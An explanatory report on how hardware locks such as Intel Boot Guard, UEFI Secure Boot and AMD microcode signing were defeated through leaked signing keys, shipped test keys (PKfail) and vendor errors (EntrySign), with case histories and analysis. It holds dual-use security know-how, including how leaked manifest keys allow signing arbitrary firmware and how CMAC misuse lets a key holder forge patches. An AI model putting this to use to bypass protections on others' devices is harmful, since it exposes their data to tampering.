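# Leaks, accidental releases and vendor errors as ways hardware locks are defeated

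## What a hardware lock depends on besides the chip

A hardware lock uses a device's chip and signed software to restrict what the device may run or do. Locks limit game consoles to licensed games and many phones to the maker's operating system, and in 2021 Nvidia put one into graphics cards to slow down cryptocurrency mining. The restriction has to hold after the sale, when the buyer can open the device, probe it and try to load any software, so chip designers treat the owner as a possible attacker.

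Much of what the lock relies on is never in the owner's possession. The maker or one of its suppliers keeps the keys on a machine. Factory test equipment, often in another country, can open every chip before it ships, and repair centres can reopen some of them afterwards. Someone at the maker decides whether to sign each software release. Locks have failed at each of these points even though the chip worked as designed.

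An imaginary games console shows where the weak points are. One company designs its chip, a foundry fabricates it, and a third firm packages and tests it. The console's maker buys the chip, adds firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware), and sells the console. An outside supplier provides some of the firmware, and studios write games for the console under licence.

### The signing key and the fuses

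The lock relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The maker publishes one and keeps the other, the signing key, secret. The maker combines the key with a piece of software to produce a signature, a short string that nobody without the key can produce. Anybody with the public number can check the signature against the software, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), divides the work among a developer who writes the code, a signer who guards the key and a verifier, which here is the console. A successful check establishes that someone who controlled the key signed this exact software, but not that they had any right to the key or meant to sign that particular build.

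The check needs a starting point that the owner cannot alter, so the maker stores it in fuses. A fuse is a bit in the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, the documentation for its Jetson modules (small computers for building into other machines), explains that a fuse value of 1 can later become 3 or 5 but never 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. The maker burns a hash of its public key (a short fingerprint computed from the key) into the fuses, then burns one more fuse that blocks most further writing.

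In secure boot, code fixed in the chip runs at every start. It compares the public key that comes with the first piece of software against the hash, then checks the software's signature. If both checks pass, it runs that software, which checks the next piece, and so on. On the Jetson, the part that relies on the fuses ends at the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and a separate scheme with its own keys takes over from there. A lock can therefore depend on several keys, and different companies may hold them.

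Whoever steals the signing key can make software that every such console accepts as genuine. Cooper and colleagues recommend keeping production keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that does little except sign, and suggest requiring two people to approve each signature. These measures protect only the copy in the module, not a second copy at the firmware supplier, and they don't stop a supplier from giving several customers the same key. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that keys leaked from one vendor can be in use on another vendor's devices.

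Making a key permanent stops the device's owner from replacing it, but it also stops the maker. Cooper and colleagues advise against making a device's root public key permanent, because a leak of the matching private key would then leave the device open with no remedy. Leaked keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on PC firmware, remain useful years later for this reason.

The maker can also burn the wrong hash. Engineers sign trial builds with test keys, which are available to more people and less protected than release keys. If the hash of a test key goes into a retail console, secure boot will work as designed but accept software signed by anyone who has that key.

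### Signing a release and taking it back

After the console goes on sale, the maker signs updates for it, and theft of the signing key is only one of the dangers. Cooper and colleagues also list unauthorised code that gets a valid signature through a mistake, weak controls, an insider or an intruder in the build system. The console cannot distinguish code signed in any of these ways, or with a stolen key, from an ordinary update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which proposes chips that stop working without a government licence, also notes that an employee of the chip maker could produce an altered firmware version without stealing the key.

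Suppose that the wrong build has gone out. The maker has two ways to withdraw it, and each has gaps.

Revocation means telling devices to stop accepting a key or a piece of software that they used to accept, and designers have to provide for it in advance. Nvidia's Jetson Thor accepts boot images signed with any of sixteen keys, and device makers can revoke fifteen of them. PCs use a deny list in rewritable memory, which can fill up. The NSA reports in its *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) that after the BlackLotus malware appeared, many machines didn't have enough memory for all the bootloader hashes that needed blocking. A revocation also has to reach the device, and while a company defending its PCs against intruders will install it, a console owner who wants to remove the lock has good reason to stay offline.

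Rollback protection blocks older software, whose signature remains valid forever. The device records the newest version it has run and will not start anything older. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* says this record is kept in tamper-evident storage. Other designs store the version number in fuses, so it can only rise. Nvidia burns some of these fuses during production, and software cannot change them, which suggests that Nvidia can raise their setting only on chips it has not yet made.

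The counter stops a device from going back to an older version, but Petrie points out that a chip last updated before a faulty version came out can still load that version at any later time, because its counter permits it. This matters for accidental releases because once people have saved a copy, the maker can protect only the devices that have already updated past it.

### Test units, device keys and the closing of production

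A chip has to be open when it leaves the foundry, or nobody could test it. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, part of an open design for security chips, describes the states a chip then moves through, which are set by one-way fuses. A raw chip does almost nothing until the tester supplies a secret value. In the test states, every debugging function is on. The chip then moves to either a development state, in which an engineer can still inspect the running processor, or a production state, in which the debugging functions are off.

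The value that opens a raw chip is the same for every unit and is part of the circuit design, so anyone with the design files has it. A leak does limited harm, because the chip cannot take its most important secrets while it is still in a test state, and someone who opens a raw chip will not find them there.

A secret shared elsewhere in manufacturing can do more damage. MITRE's *CWE-1273*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, describes the risk when the designer, the foundry and the test firm all need the same unlock credentials but have different secrecy practices. In its hypothetical example, the foundry sends one customer's credentials to the team serving another customer, and that team lets them leak. MITRE's *CWE-1297* adds a hypothetical case in which a test house leaks a key that can unlock a whole generation of chips. Neither entry counts real cases,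 but Intel employees submitted both, so the concern at least comes from people who make chips. They recommend a separate credential for each chip, so that one leak unlocks only one.

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a stricter process that does not rely on the foundry or the test house to keep secrets. Chips travel between sites in a locked state, and on the factory floor only the chip and one server with its own security module handle secret material. The process still depends on the foundry and the test house not conspiring against it.

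Each console also gets its device key at this stage. This is a secret stored in the individual unit or, in some products, in every unit of a model. It decrypts content or proves to a distant server that the console is genuine, but unlike a signing key, it cannot sign software. A thief who has one console's key can impersonate that console, and if the whole model shares the key, the thief can read whatever the maker encrypted for that model. The order of work at this stage matters. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for makers who build the alliance's open security block into their chips, has the tester program the unlock tokens first, then the secure-boot hashes and the unit's unique secret, then obtain a certificate for that secret, and finally move the chip to production. During this process, the tester can also program a fuse that disables rollback protection.

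Besides the chip, a hardware lock depends largely on procedures and the people who follow them. Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, a guide to an older line of chips, acknowledges that a factory floor may not be very secure and has device makers encrypt the fuse data they send there. The chips hold 64 keys for this purpose, and Nvidia can assign 46 of them to device makers. Before releasing a key, a key custodian at Nvidia contacts the customer, for instance by phone, and the two compare a string of digits to make sure that the request is real.

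Console makers build development units, with certain protections turned off, for their own engineers and for licensed studios. A studio can lose or sell a unit, or go bankrupt while it still has some. How much a stray unit reveals depends on its design. OpenTitan derives different keys in each life-cycle state, so a development unit does not produce the keys of a retail one. If a maker puts the same secrets in both, a stray development unit can expose the secrets of retail units. Licensees also receive manuals and source code, which can reach a law firm too if the maker goes to court over its technology and its lawyers need the design documents.

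After the chip company and then the device maker have run their tests, the device maker must burn the last fuse, "Manufacturing Complete", on the retail units. If it forgets, according to MITRE, the product ships with its factory privileges intact. Lenovo acknowledges in *Intel SPS End of Manufacturing Not Executed for Certain ThinkSystem SR670V2 Servers* that it made this mistake, leaving servers of this model in manufacturing mode from about June 2021 to July 2023. It learned of the omission from a customer in December 2023. Someone with privileged access to the machine, or with access to its insides, could have changed or disabled Boot Guard. Lenovo rated the severity low, which is reasonable for a server in a guarded room. The same omission would be far worse on a console, where the lock is meant to restrain the person who has access to the insides.

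### The repair centre

When the console breaks and is returned, a technician may need functions that the factory switched off to diagnose it. The two open designs provide them differently. OpenTitan doesn't allow a production chip to be unlocked temporarily, because an outsider could take over the device without its processor detecting it. Instead, the chip must enter a permanent repair state, after which it can never return to normal service. Entry requires a token unique to that unit, and the hardware erases the owner's data first. A maker can also choose a production state from which repair is impossible. The CHIPS Alliance design permits debugging in production for anyone who can respond with the right signature, with up to eight levels of privilege. This is more practical, but it creates more private keys to guard.

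A company that repairs consoles and returns them to their owners cannot put them into an irreversible state. Such companies tend to build in a service mode, a start-up state that relaxes or replaces the normal checks, and to give repair centres the tool that triggers it. Each centre can then unlock retail consoles, and if the tool works on every console of that model, one leaked copy is enough to defeat the lock on all of them.

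### Leaks, errors and attacks

All of these failures follow what can be called the leak or error route, in which a secret, tool or unit left the maker or its partners, or the maker shipped something wrong. In a technical attack, someone compromises the device by analysing or manipulating it or its software, without using leaked material or a release mistake.

Shipping the wrong key, build or tool counts as a vendor error here, but an ordinary programming bug that someone finds by analysis does not. Counting such bugs would make nearly every broken lock the maker's error, since the maker shipped those mistakes too. Three failures of PC secure boot that the NSA describes show the difference. PKfail was a vendor error because vendors sold machines with test certificates still installed. The other two were technical attacks. BlackLotus exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, and BootHole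 exploited one in GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux machines.

A leak or error can also do more or less of the work, and three terms mark how much:

- **Sole:** it defeats the lock alone. Nvidia's 470.05 driver switched off the company's own mining limit, and users had only to install it.
- **Enabling:** it makes a technical attack possible. AMD protected updates to its processors' microcode, their lowest layer of control, with a key that NIST had printed as an example, and Matrosov and Pagani describe how Google researchers who noticed this could craft updates that the processors accept.
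- **Accelerating:** it speeds up an attack that would have come anyway. Boot keys for Sony's PlayStation 5 reportedly appeared online around New Year 2026, and TechSpot expected them to hasten the work of people already trying to break the console.

A few cases fall between a leak or vendor error and a technical attack, and this report labels them borderline wherever they come up. AMD's case is borderline because the company shipped the wrong key, but discovering this took skilled analysis. The PlayStation 5 case is borderline because nobody has established how the keys got out. They may have leaked from Sony or a supplier, or someone may have read them out of a chip, which would be a technical attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, the keys would let people try to decrypt and study the bootloader, and Sony cannot change them in consoles already sold.

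## Signing keys that leaked from manufacturers and suppliers

Intel Boot Guard is a hardware lock that stops a PC from starting firmware its manufacturer did not sign, even if someone has opened the case and rewritten the flash chip that stores the firmware. Between 2022 and 2025, private keys for Boot Guard leaked through a contract manufacturer, an extortion gang and a company that accidentally published its own. PCs already sold with those keys cannot switch to new ones.

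### How Boot Guard checks the firmware

Intel has left Boot Guard largely undocumented in public, so much of what outsiders know comes from researchers who took it apart. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), from the firmware security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, and *Intel® Boot Guard*, a guide from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describe the same sequence:

1. The processor finds a start-up module in the flash chip and loads it into protected memory. Intel writes and signs this module. The processor checks the signature using a hash of Intel's public key, which nobody can change after manufacture.
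2. The start-up module reads the key manifest, a small file that the PC's manufacturer has signed. It checks the file's public key against the manufacturer's hash in the chipset's fuses, then checks the signature.
3. The key manifest contains the hash of a second public key. With this key, the start-up module checks the boot policy manifest, another file from the manufacturer.
4. The boot policy manifest contains a hash of the first block of firmware. The start-up module hashes the block in flash, and if the results agree, the processor runs it.

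Intel's module checks only the first block of the firmware because checking all of it would take too long. That block then checks the rest using a method the manufacturer chose.

Intel put the key manifest between the fuses and the boot policy so that a manufacturer can use one manifest key for a whole series of PCs and a different policy key for each model. If a policy key leaks, the manufacturer signs a new key manifest that names a new policy key and sends it out in a firmware update. This works only if rollback protection stops people from writing the old files back. A leaked manifest key can't be replaced this way, because its hash is burned into the fuses.

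Some manufacturers gave up this flexibility. Binarly examined Lenovo's publicly available firmware and found 72 manifest keys and 74 policy keys in use since 2015. On various ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktops, Lenovo had used one key for both jobs, so anyone who obtained the policy key would also have the permanent key.

### What each key can sign

The leaks contained several kinds of key besides the two for Boot Guard's manifests. The table also lists Intel's own key for the start-up module for comparison, but no leak is known to have included it.

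| Private key | Who normally has it | What someone who obtained it could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up module key | Intel | A replacement start-up module that skips every later check |
| Manifest key | PC manufacturer | A key manifest that names a policy key of their own, and through it any firmware |
| Policy key | PC manufacturer | A boot policy manifest that approves any first block of firmware |
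| Image-signing key | PC manufacturer | Firmware images that look like the manufacturer's own updates |
| Intel "OEM" debug key | Intel and the manufacturers it supplies | On certain platforms, boot policies, some auxiliary firmware and tokens that open debugging functions |

Someone with either of the two manifest-related keys can take over the whole firmware. The first block is supposed to check everything after it, but an attacker who writes their own first block can leave out that check. Each key works only on PCs configured to accept it. An MSI manifest key, for example, works on MSI machines with the matching hash in their fuses but not on a Dell.

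The forged firmware also has to get into the flash chip. The CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) says an attacker would need physical access or a privileged software update mechanism. A remote intruder may therefore have to get around the chip's write protection first, which makes the leaked key an enabling factor. An owner who wants to run different firmware can open the PC's case and write to the chip directly. In that case the leak is close to a sole cause, since the owner only has to build and install the firmware and doesn't need a flaw in Boot Guard.

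### How the keys got out

In October 2022, about 6 GB of firmware code for Alder Lake, then Intel's newest generation of PC processors, appeared on GitHub. The account that posted it seemed to belong to an employee of LC Future Center (LCFC), a Chinese contract manufacturer that builds laptops for Lenovo and other brands. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Confirms Alder Lake BIOS Source Code Leak, New Details Emerge* (2022) reports that one document referred to Lenovo's test information and that many files carried the name of Insyde, a firmware supplier that works with Lenovo. The collection combined Intel's reference code with additions by Insyde and Lenovo. The repository later disappeared from GitHub, but people had already copied it widely.

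Intel confirmed that the leaked source code was its own and attributed the leak to a third party. It told Tom's Hardware that it did not expect new vulnerabilities because its security does not rely on obscurity. That answer is reasonable for source code but not for private signing keys. Matrosov and Pagani count five private Boot Guard keys in the collection, along with one for Intel's sensor hub, a component with its own firmware. Together the keys affect 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. It is not known whether the person who uploaded the material made an honest mistake or meant harm, but either way it left through a partner.

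Binarly at first underestimated the damage. In November 2022, it counted eight Boot Guard keys, a pair for each of four product lines, and found no device that used any of them. The later report does not explain its lower count of five. Because one of the start-up modules contained a debug marker, the company thought the keys belonged to test builds and would probably never appear in products on sale. By July 2023, it had found them in Intel and Supermicro devices.

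In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into the network of MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops, motherboards and graphics cards, stole private keys and demanded $4 million. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023), MSI confirmed the breach in early April and urged customers to download firmware only from its own website. After saying that MSI had decided not to pay, the group began to publish the stolen data, a 1.5 TB archive that included firmware source code and production databases. Extortionists had stolen code-signing certificates from Nvidia the year before.

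Matrosov and Pagani found 27 image-signing keys in the MSI archive, which affect 57 products, and four Boot Guard keys, which affect 116. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), published in July, gives the second figure as 166. The correct number is almost certainly 116, which Help Net Security and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) had both reported in May, and which Matrosov and Pagani gave again when they returned to the data two years later. All four accounts give the same figure of 57, so 166 looks like a typing error. Because all these figures come from Binarly, their agreement establishes what Binarly counted but does not independently confirm the count.

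A thief with access to a firmware maker's network might also plant code in the updates the company sends to customers. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and found no malicious changes.

Clevo, which makes laptops and their firmware for various brands to sell under their own names, leaked private keys in an update package. Someone on a firmware forum noticed the keys in early 2025, and Thierry Laurion told Binarly about them that March. The unpacked package was about 400 MB and, according to Matrosov and Pagani, contained user manuals and internal tools as well as the firmware. One of the tools had a manifest key and a policy key built into it, and the package also contained both keys as unencrypted files.

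Whoever assembled the update seems to have included Clevo's signing tool by mistake, which made the keys available to anyone who downloaded the update. The leak required no break-in or disloyal employee. If Clevo had kept its production keys in a hardware security module, as Cooper and colleagues advise, the tool would not have needed to contain them.

### One supplier's key in another brand's machines

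Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists fifteen firmware images that rely on the Clevo keys. Twelve are for Gigabyte laptops, one is for a laptop sold as the XPG Xenia, and two have no brand in their names. Their release dates run from March 2023 to February 2025. Clevo built all of these machines, but a Gigabyte owner who read about the leak would have had no obvious reason to worry.

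The full list of affected brands may be longer. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies coordinate their responses to security flaws, notified 25 organisations. Its notice, last revised in October 2025, listed seven as unaffected. The center had no statement from the other eighteen, including Gigabyte and Clevo itself.

Contract manufacturing does not explain every shared key. Binarly found a leaked LCFC key in both Intel and Supermicro devices, the first time it had seen two manufacturers with the same Boot Guard key. Binarly suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers instead of letting them make their own.

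Intel's public statements suggest a different explanation. After the MSI leak, Intel told ServeTheHome that PC manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel signing keys (*Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, a post from Intel's product security team, says that Intel keeps its production signing keys in hardware security modules and that, to its knowledge, none has leaked. It says the Intel keys in the leaks were test keys, which Intel gives manufacturers for firmware development. Intel acknowledges that some of these ended up in finished products despite its documentation and training. If several manufacturers receive the same test key and more than one forgets to replace it, their products will unintentionally share a key, much as happened with PKfail.

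Binarly found the "OEM" debug key from the MSI archive in leaked ASUS source code too, and then in devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. On platforms that use it, the key can sign the boot policy and the firmware for power management and sensors. It can also sign tokens that let someone control the manufacturer's parts of the chip through a USB debugging connection. Binarly thought the key might be left over from pre-production work and noted that production hardware should have been protected from such keys.

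Nobody obtained the key for Intel's start-up module, so Intel's post is right to reject the claim that the leaks made billions of computers vulnerable. But Boot Guard relies on the manufacturer's key as much as on Intel's, so the safety of Intel's key doesn't protect an MSI laptop whose manifest key was compromised. Intel's design leaves the most important permanent secret, the manufacturer's key, with dozens of other companies, some of which kept it next to their source code.

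### Why the sold machines stay exposed

After the Clevo leak, Matrosov and Pagani searched Binarly's firmware collection for every leaked Boot Guard key and sorted the results by release date. The share of firmware that used a leaked key peaked around 2023, when the LCFC and MSI keys were already public. Some firmware from 2025 still used a leaked key, even without counting Clevo's.

The manufacturer of an affected model must still release firmware under a key that has been public for two years, because the PCs it has sold accept only a key manifest signed with that key. It can burn a new key's hash only into PCs it has yet to build. Binarly concluded that owners should treat affected PCs as if Boot Guard were switched off.

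A leak of policy keys alone could have been repaired, but all three leaks also included manifest keys. What remains is the advice, given by both Intel and MSI, to install firmware only from the manufacturer. This helps people who might otherwise install a tampered download, but it doesn't stop owners who want to remove the lock.

### What people have done with the Boot Guard keys

Security specialists disagreed in May 2023 about what would follow the MSI leak. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Dark Reading to expect incidents for years, because few people update their firmware. Bud Broomhead of Viakoo, another security company, considered the threat to MSI devices fairly low because an attack would take many steps.

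So far, the public evidence is closer to Broomhead's view. Matrosov and Pagani report many devices that trust leaked keys but no attack that used one. The CERT Coordination Center likewise describes only what an attacker could do with Clevo's leaked keys. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025), a database entry on the Clevo leak, gives it a severity of 7.6 out of 10 but an EPSS score of 0.00017. That score is a statistical forecast of about a one in 6,000 chance that anyone will exploit the flaw within the next thirty days.

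The forecast and the lack of reported attacks are weak evidence of how the lock affects owners. Malicious firmware starts before the operating system and is hard to detect, so some attacks could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, security companies look for attacks on other people's computers. Someone who used a Clevo key to install their own firmware on their own laptop would have no victim to report it, so these figures would not include them. In 2022, Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that the Alder Lake code might indirectly help coreboot, an open-source replacement for manufacturers' firmware, but could not say whether it would. The keys clearly make such replacements possible on the affected machines, but the number of people who have installed one is unknown.

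### Android keys that could be replaced

Malware authors have used leaked keys that belonged to makers of Android phones and tablets. Łukasz Siewierski of Google's Android security team filed a report on the keys on 11 November 2022, and Google made it public on 30 November. According to Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), the report listed ten platform certificates, along with samples of malware signed with the matching private keys. The companies affected included Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek, and two small firms, Revoview and Szroco. Szroco makes Walmart's Onn tablets.

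A device maker uses its platform key to sign the central "android" application, which runs with system privileges. According to Google's report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, any other app signed with the same key can ask to run under the same identity, which gives it the same access to the operating system and the user's data.

Accounts of the leak disagree about what else the keys could do. Chainguard, a software security company, wrote that makers use these keys to ship device updates, while 9to5Google described them as the keys that show a phone's version of Android to be genuine. According to Rapid7's more precise account, makers sign over-the-air system updates with different keys, so an attacker could not use the leaked ones to send out a false update. An attacker could use them to break the barrier between ordinary apps and the system, but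 not to replace the operating system on a locked phone. The leak is therefore a useful comparison with Boot Guard, but it is not an example of a defeated hardware lock.

Nobody has publicly established how the keys leaked. Phones do not contain the private keys, so the leak most likely came from the manufacturers or their partners. Rapid7 noted that the malware was adware, a crude use for such powerful keys, and inferred that the keys might have been widely available. Some samples had reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, as early as 2016. If they were already signed with the leaked keys by then, the problem went unreported for about six years.

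The leaked keys were used, but it is less clear how much harm this caused. Google told 9to5Google that it had no indication that the malware was ever on its Play Store, and that its malware scanner could detect it. According to TechSpot, Samsung said it knew of no security incidents involving the vulnerability. These statements suggest that if there were many victims, they had installed apps from outside the Play Store.

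Unlike with Boot Guard, phone makers could replace the platform certificate by sending out an update, because the certificate is part of the phone's system software and the keys for system updates had not leaked. Google recommended this and also asked makers to sign as few apps as possible with the platform key. Samsung had used its key to sign its payment service, Bixby assistant, phone app and many others. Someone with the key could have made a malicious update to any of these apps that Android would install over the original.

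Google said that manufacturers had acted promptly and, according to 9to5Google, that they were first warned in May 2022. But in December, Schneier (2022) reported in *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* that app updates signed with Samsung's compromised key were still coming out. The makers may have added other protections by then, but they had not finished replacing the keys. Phones too old to receive updates will never get a new certificate, which leaves their owners in much the same position as the owner of a PC with the wrong hash in its fuses.

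## Test keys, sample keys and faulty signatures in shipped products

A maker can lose control of what its devices accept even if nobody steals its production keys. PC makers sold hundreds of models with a test key they should have replaced. AMD's processors checked updates with a key published in a US government standard, and Sony signed PlayStation 3 software in a way that let outsiders calculate its private keys. Shipping the test key was a vendor error, but the AMD and Sony cases are borderline.

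### PKfail: PCs sold with a test key

Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware. UEFI, the industry standard for PC firmware, includes a separate lock called Secure Boot, which checks what the firmware loads next, such as the Windows or Linux bootloader. The PC keeps an allow list of trusted keys and software and a deny list of software it must refuse to start. A change to either list must be signed with a Key Exchange Key, and a new Key Exchange Key must be signed with the top-level Platform Key. The PC's maker should generate its own Platform Key and keep the private half secret.

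Anyone else with that private key can approve their own Key Exchange Key, use it to add another key to the allow list, and start their own software with Secure Boot still on. They first need administrator rights on the PC or physical access to it.

Most PC makers build their firmware from code sold by a few specialist suppliers. One of these, American Megatrends (AMI), includes a Platform Key so that engineers can build and test the firmware before the maker has created its own key. Its certificate is named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the warning had no effect because no automatic check looks for such a label before a product ships and the PC only compares signatures with the keys in its database, so a person had to remember to replace the key.

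AMI told the center that it provides test keys for development, not production. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor, said that every independent firmware supplier had at some point worked with a partner who failed to replace the test keys.

Shipping a test key is much worse if its private half becomes public, as happened with one key. According to Matrosov and Pagani, a repository containing AMI's reference code, additions by the hardware manufacturer AAeon, and private keys appeared on GitHub in January 2023. It stayed public until June, when GitHub received a copyright complaint. TechSpot, reporting Binarly's first findings in 2024, dated the leak to late 2022. Matrosov and Pagani's account is later, more specific and probably correct.

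Nobody seems to have noticed the key's significance for another year. In 2024, Binarly staff were adding a Secure Boot feature to the company's firmware scanner when they saw the "DO NOT TRUST" label on some devices. They soon found the private half of one key with that label in the AAeon material. Binarly published the discovery that July under the name PKfail.

### How many products had test keys

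Matrosov and Pagani extracted the Platform Key from each of 80,000 firmware images, covering more than ten years and every major PC vendor, and looked for keys that were never meant for production. They found 22 different ones. About 10% of all the images contained such a key, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. One AMI test key appeared in 483 products from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, with release dates from January 2015 to March 2024.

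These are shares of firmware images, not of PCs in use, so a popular laptop may count for no more than a rare server board. Binarly also set up a free website where people could upload firmware for checking. They uploaded 13,125 images, of which 1,380 (10.5%) had an untrusted key. Users chose what to upload and may have had reason to suspect their machines, but the result is very close to the one from Binarly's own collection.

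An outsider could use the leaked key to attack only some of the affected products. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reported 813 products with untrusted test keys of any kind, while TechSpot reported just over 200 models with the key from GitHub. To attack the rest, an outsider would need a private key that nobody is known to have published. However, the AAeon repository contained a private key next to AMI's source code, which suggests that firmware customers routinely received such keys, and any of those customers could leak another.

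PKfail had a better outcome than the Boot Guard leaks because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory, not in fuses. A maker can replace it with a firmware update, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that also replaces it. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the share of affected firmware was rising until the disclosure and then fell sharply. By May 2025 they had found no affected devices among that year's releases, and in October they reported almost none. Publicity evidently reduced the problem in new products, probably because anyone who knows to look can search for the words "DO NOT TRUST".

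Intel told the CERT Coordination Center that it no longer supported the products on the list. The center's notice covered fifteen companies, and nine of them, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, still had the status "unknown" in January 2025.

PKfail weakened most PC owners' protection against intruders but did not free them from a restriction, since they can usually switch Secure Boot off in the settings. A test key in the fuses of a locked device would be more serious. Binarly may have found an example in Supermicro's servers, on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for administering the server remotely. The controller's bootloader was signed with a key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", and Binarly thought the public half might be in one-time programmable memory, which works like fuses.

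Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as closely as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but doubted that it was guarded as closely, because the production certificates had shorter lifetimes and names that suggested a hardware security module. When Matrosov and Pagani checked again months later, Supermicro was still signing parts of the firmware with the test key.

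### EntrySign: AMD's published key

AMD issues microcode patches to correct faults in processors it has already sold, and each processor should accept only patches that AMD signed. The patch comes with a public key. The processor hashes the key to confirm that it is AMD's, then hashes the patch and checks the result against the signature. Because both checks depend on the hash, a forger who can make two different inputs produce the same hash can substitute one for the other without the processor detecting it.

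A proper hash function makes such pairs practically impossible to find, even for someone who knows exactly how it works. AMD instead used CMAC, a message authentication code, which is a checksum for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC prevents someone without the key from altering a message and producing the right checksum for it, but it was not designed to stop a forger who has the key.

CMAC processes a message in blocks. It mixes each block into a running value and encrypts the result with the key, and the last result is the checksum. Anyone with the key can also run the encryption backwards. In a toy version with single digits, mixing means adding, the secret encryption step means multiplying by 3 and adding 4, and only the last digit is kept each time. Starting from 0, the message 2, 5, 1 produces the running values 0, 9 and 4, so its checksum is 4.

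Suppose a forger wants the message to begin with 8. The first running value is now 8 instead of 0. To get back to the genuine sequence, the second value must be 9, and reversing the secret step shows that only 5 encrypts to 9. The second digit must therefore be 7, because 8 + 7 ends in 5. The forged message 8, 7, 1 has the same checksum of 4. The real function uses 128-bit blocks, so nobody could guess the correcting block, but anyone with the key can find it with one short calculation.

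The design therefore relied on a secret that every processor had to contain. Google points out that extracting the key from one chip is enough to compromise every other chip that shares it (quoted on a security mailing list in Solar Designer, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*). Google suggests several ways to extract the key, such as reading the chip's permanent memory with an electron microscope or measuring its power use during a check.

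Google's researchers recognised a key from a first-generation AMD Zen processor as the example key in NIST's CMAC specification. AMD had kept using the key until at least Zen 4.

With the key, the researchers broke both uses of the hash by creating new public keys with the same hash as AMD's and a patch that could reuse the signature from a different message AMD had signed. To demonstrate the result without doing harm, they published a patch that makes the processor's random number instruction always return 4. According to Google's February 2025 advisory, as Solar Designer reproduced it, the patch also marks the number as invalid, so correctly written software will not use it. The researchers tested the patch on a server processor and a laptop processor.

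Loading a forged patch requires administrator rights on the host machine, outside any virtual machine. Some AMD server processors have a feature called SEV-SNP, which encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the company running the server cannot read it. That company has administrator rights, so it could use forged microcode to defeat the feature and read or alter the customer's data.

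### How AMD responded

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD dated the first server fixes 13 December, and Google withheld the technical details until 5 March 2025 to give customers time to install the fixes. Some of the information got out early. On 21 January, Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, noticed that ASUS had mentioned the flaw on a download page for motherboard firmware. ASUS deleted the mention within about a day, but outsiders could already study the patched firmware.

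AMD replaced CMAC in the patch check with a custom secure hash function. It also updated the Secure Processor, a separate security controller in the chip, so that the new check is in place before the main processor cores can load a patch. Cloud customers can check whether the fix is active without relying on the provider, by reading the signed report that SEV-SNP produces about the machine.

AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April 2025. That August, *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), by one of the people who found the flaw, described running arbitrary microcode on every generation from Zen to Zen 5. Google traced the NIST key only to "at least" Zen 4, so it is unclear whether Zen 5 also used it. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (MiTAC, 2025), a server maker's notice that repeats AMD's bulletin.

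According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update cannot fix the flaw completely, because the new check has to come in a firmware update from the maker of the PC or server. Without that firmware update, a machine cannot verify patches in the new format, and the latest microcode it can get from an updated operating system is from October 2025. Owners who want to keep writing their own microcode can keep the old firmware, but they will miss AMD's later fixes.

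### Was AMD's mistake the key or the algorithm?

The argument for calling this a vendor error is that AMD shipped a constant that should never have been in a product. CMAC is not weak when used for its intended purpose, and AMD's signing key was never at risk. Matrosov and Pagani take this view, identifying the reuse of the NIST example as the root cause and including the case in a survey of bad key management.

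Solar Designer argues the opposite, that AMD's error was choosing CMAC without understanding it and that the attack was ordinary cryptanalysis. The researchers apparently had the key before they realised where it came from, so they could have done the same with any other fixed key. AMD seems to have chosen an example key because it did not think the key needed to be secret. That would have been correct for HMAC, a related function that builds on a proper hash and remains as strong as that hash even if everyone knows the key. Google and AMD similarly describe the cause as a flaw in the verification method.

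Later work supports Solar Designer. *The Angry Path to Zen* (2025), a talk about tools for writing AMD microcode, describes reading the permanent memory of a Zen 1 processor with an electron microscope. Determined researchers could probably have recovered a secret key from a chip in the same way. If so, publishing the key in a standard saved an attacker some work at most, and the misuse of CMAC was the decisive factor. The case remains borderline, but it is closer to a technical attack than the use of a published sample key suggests.

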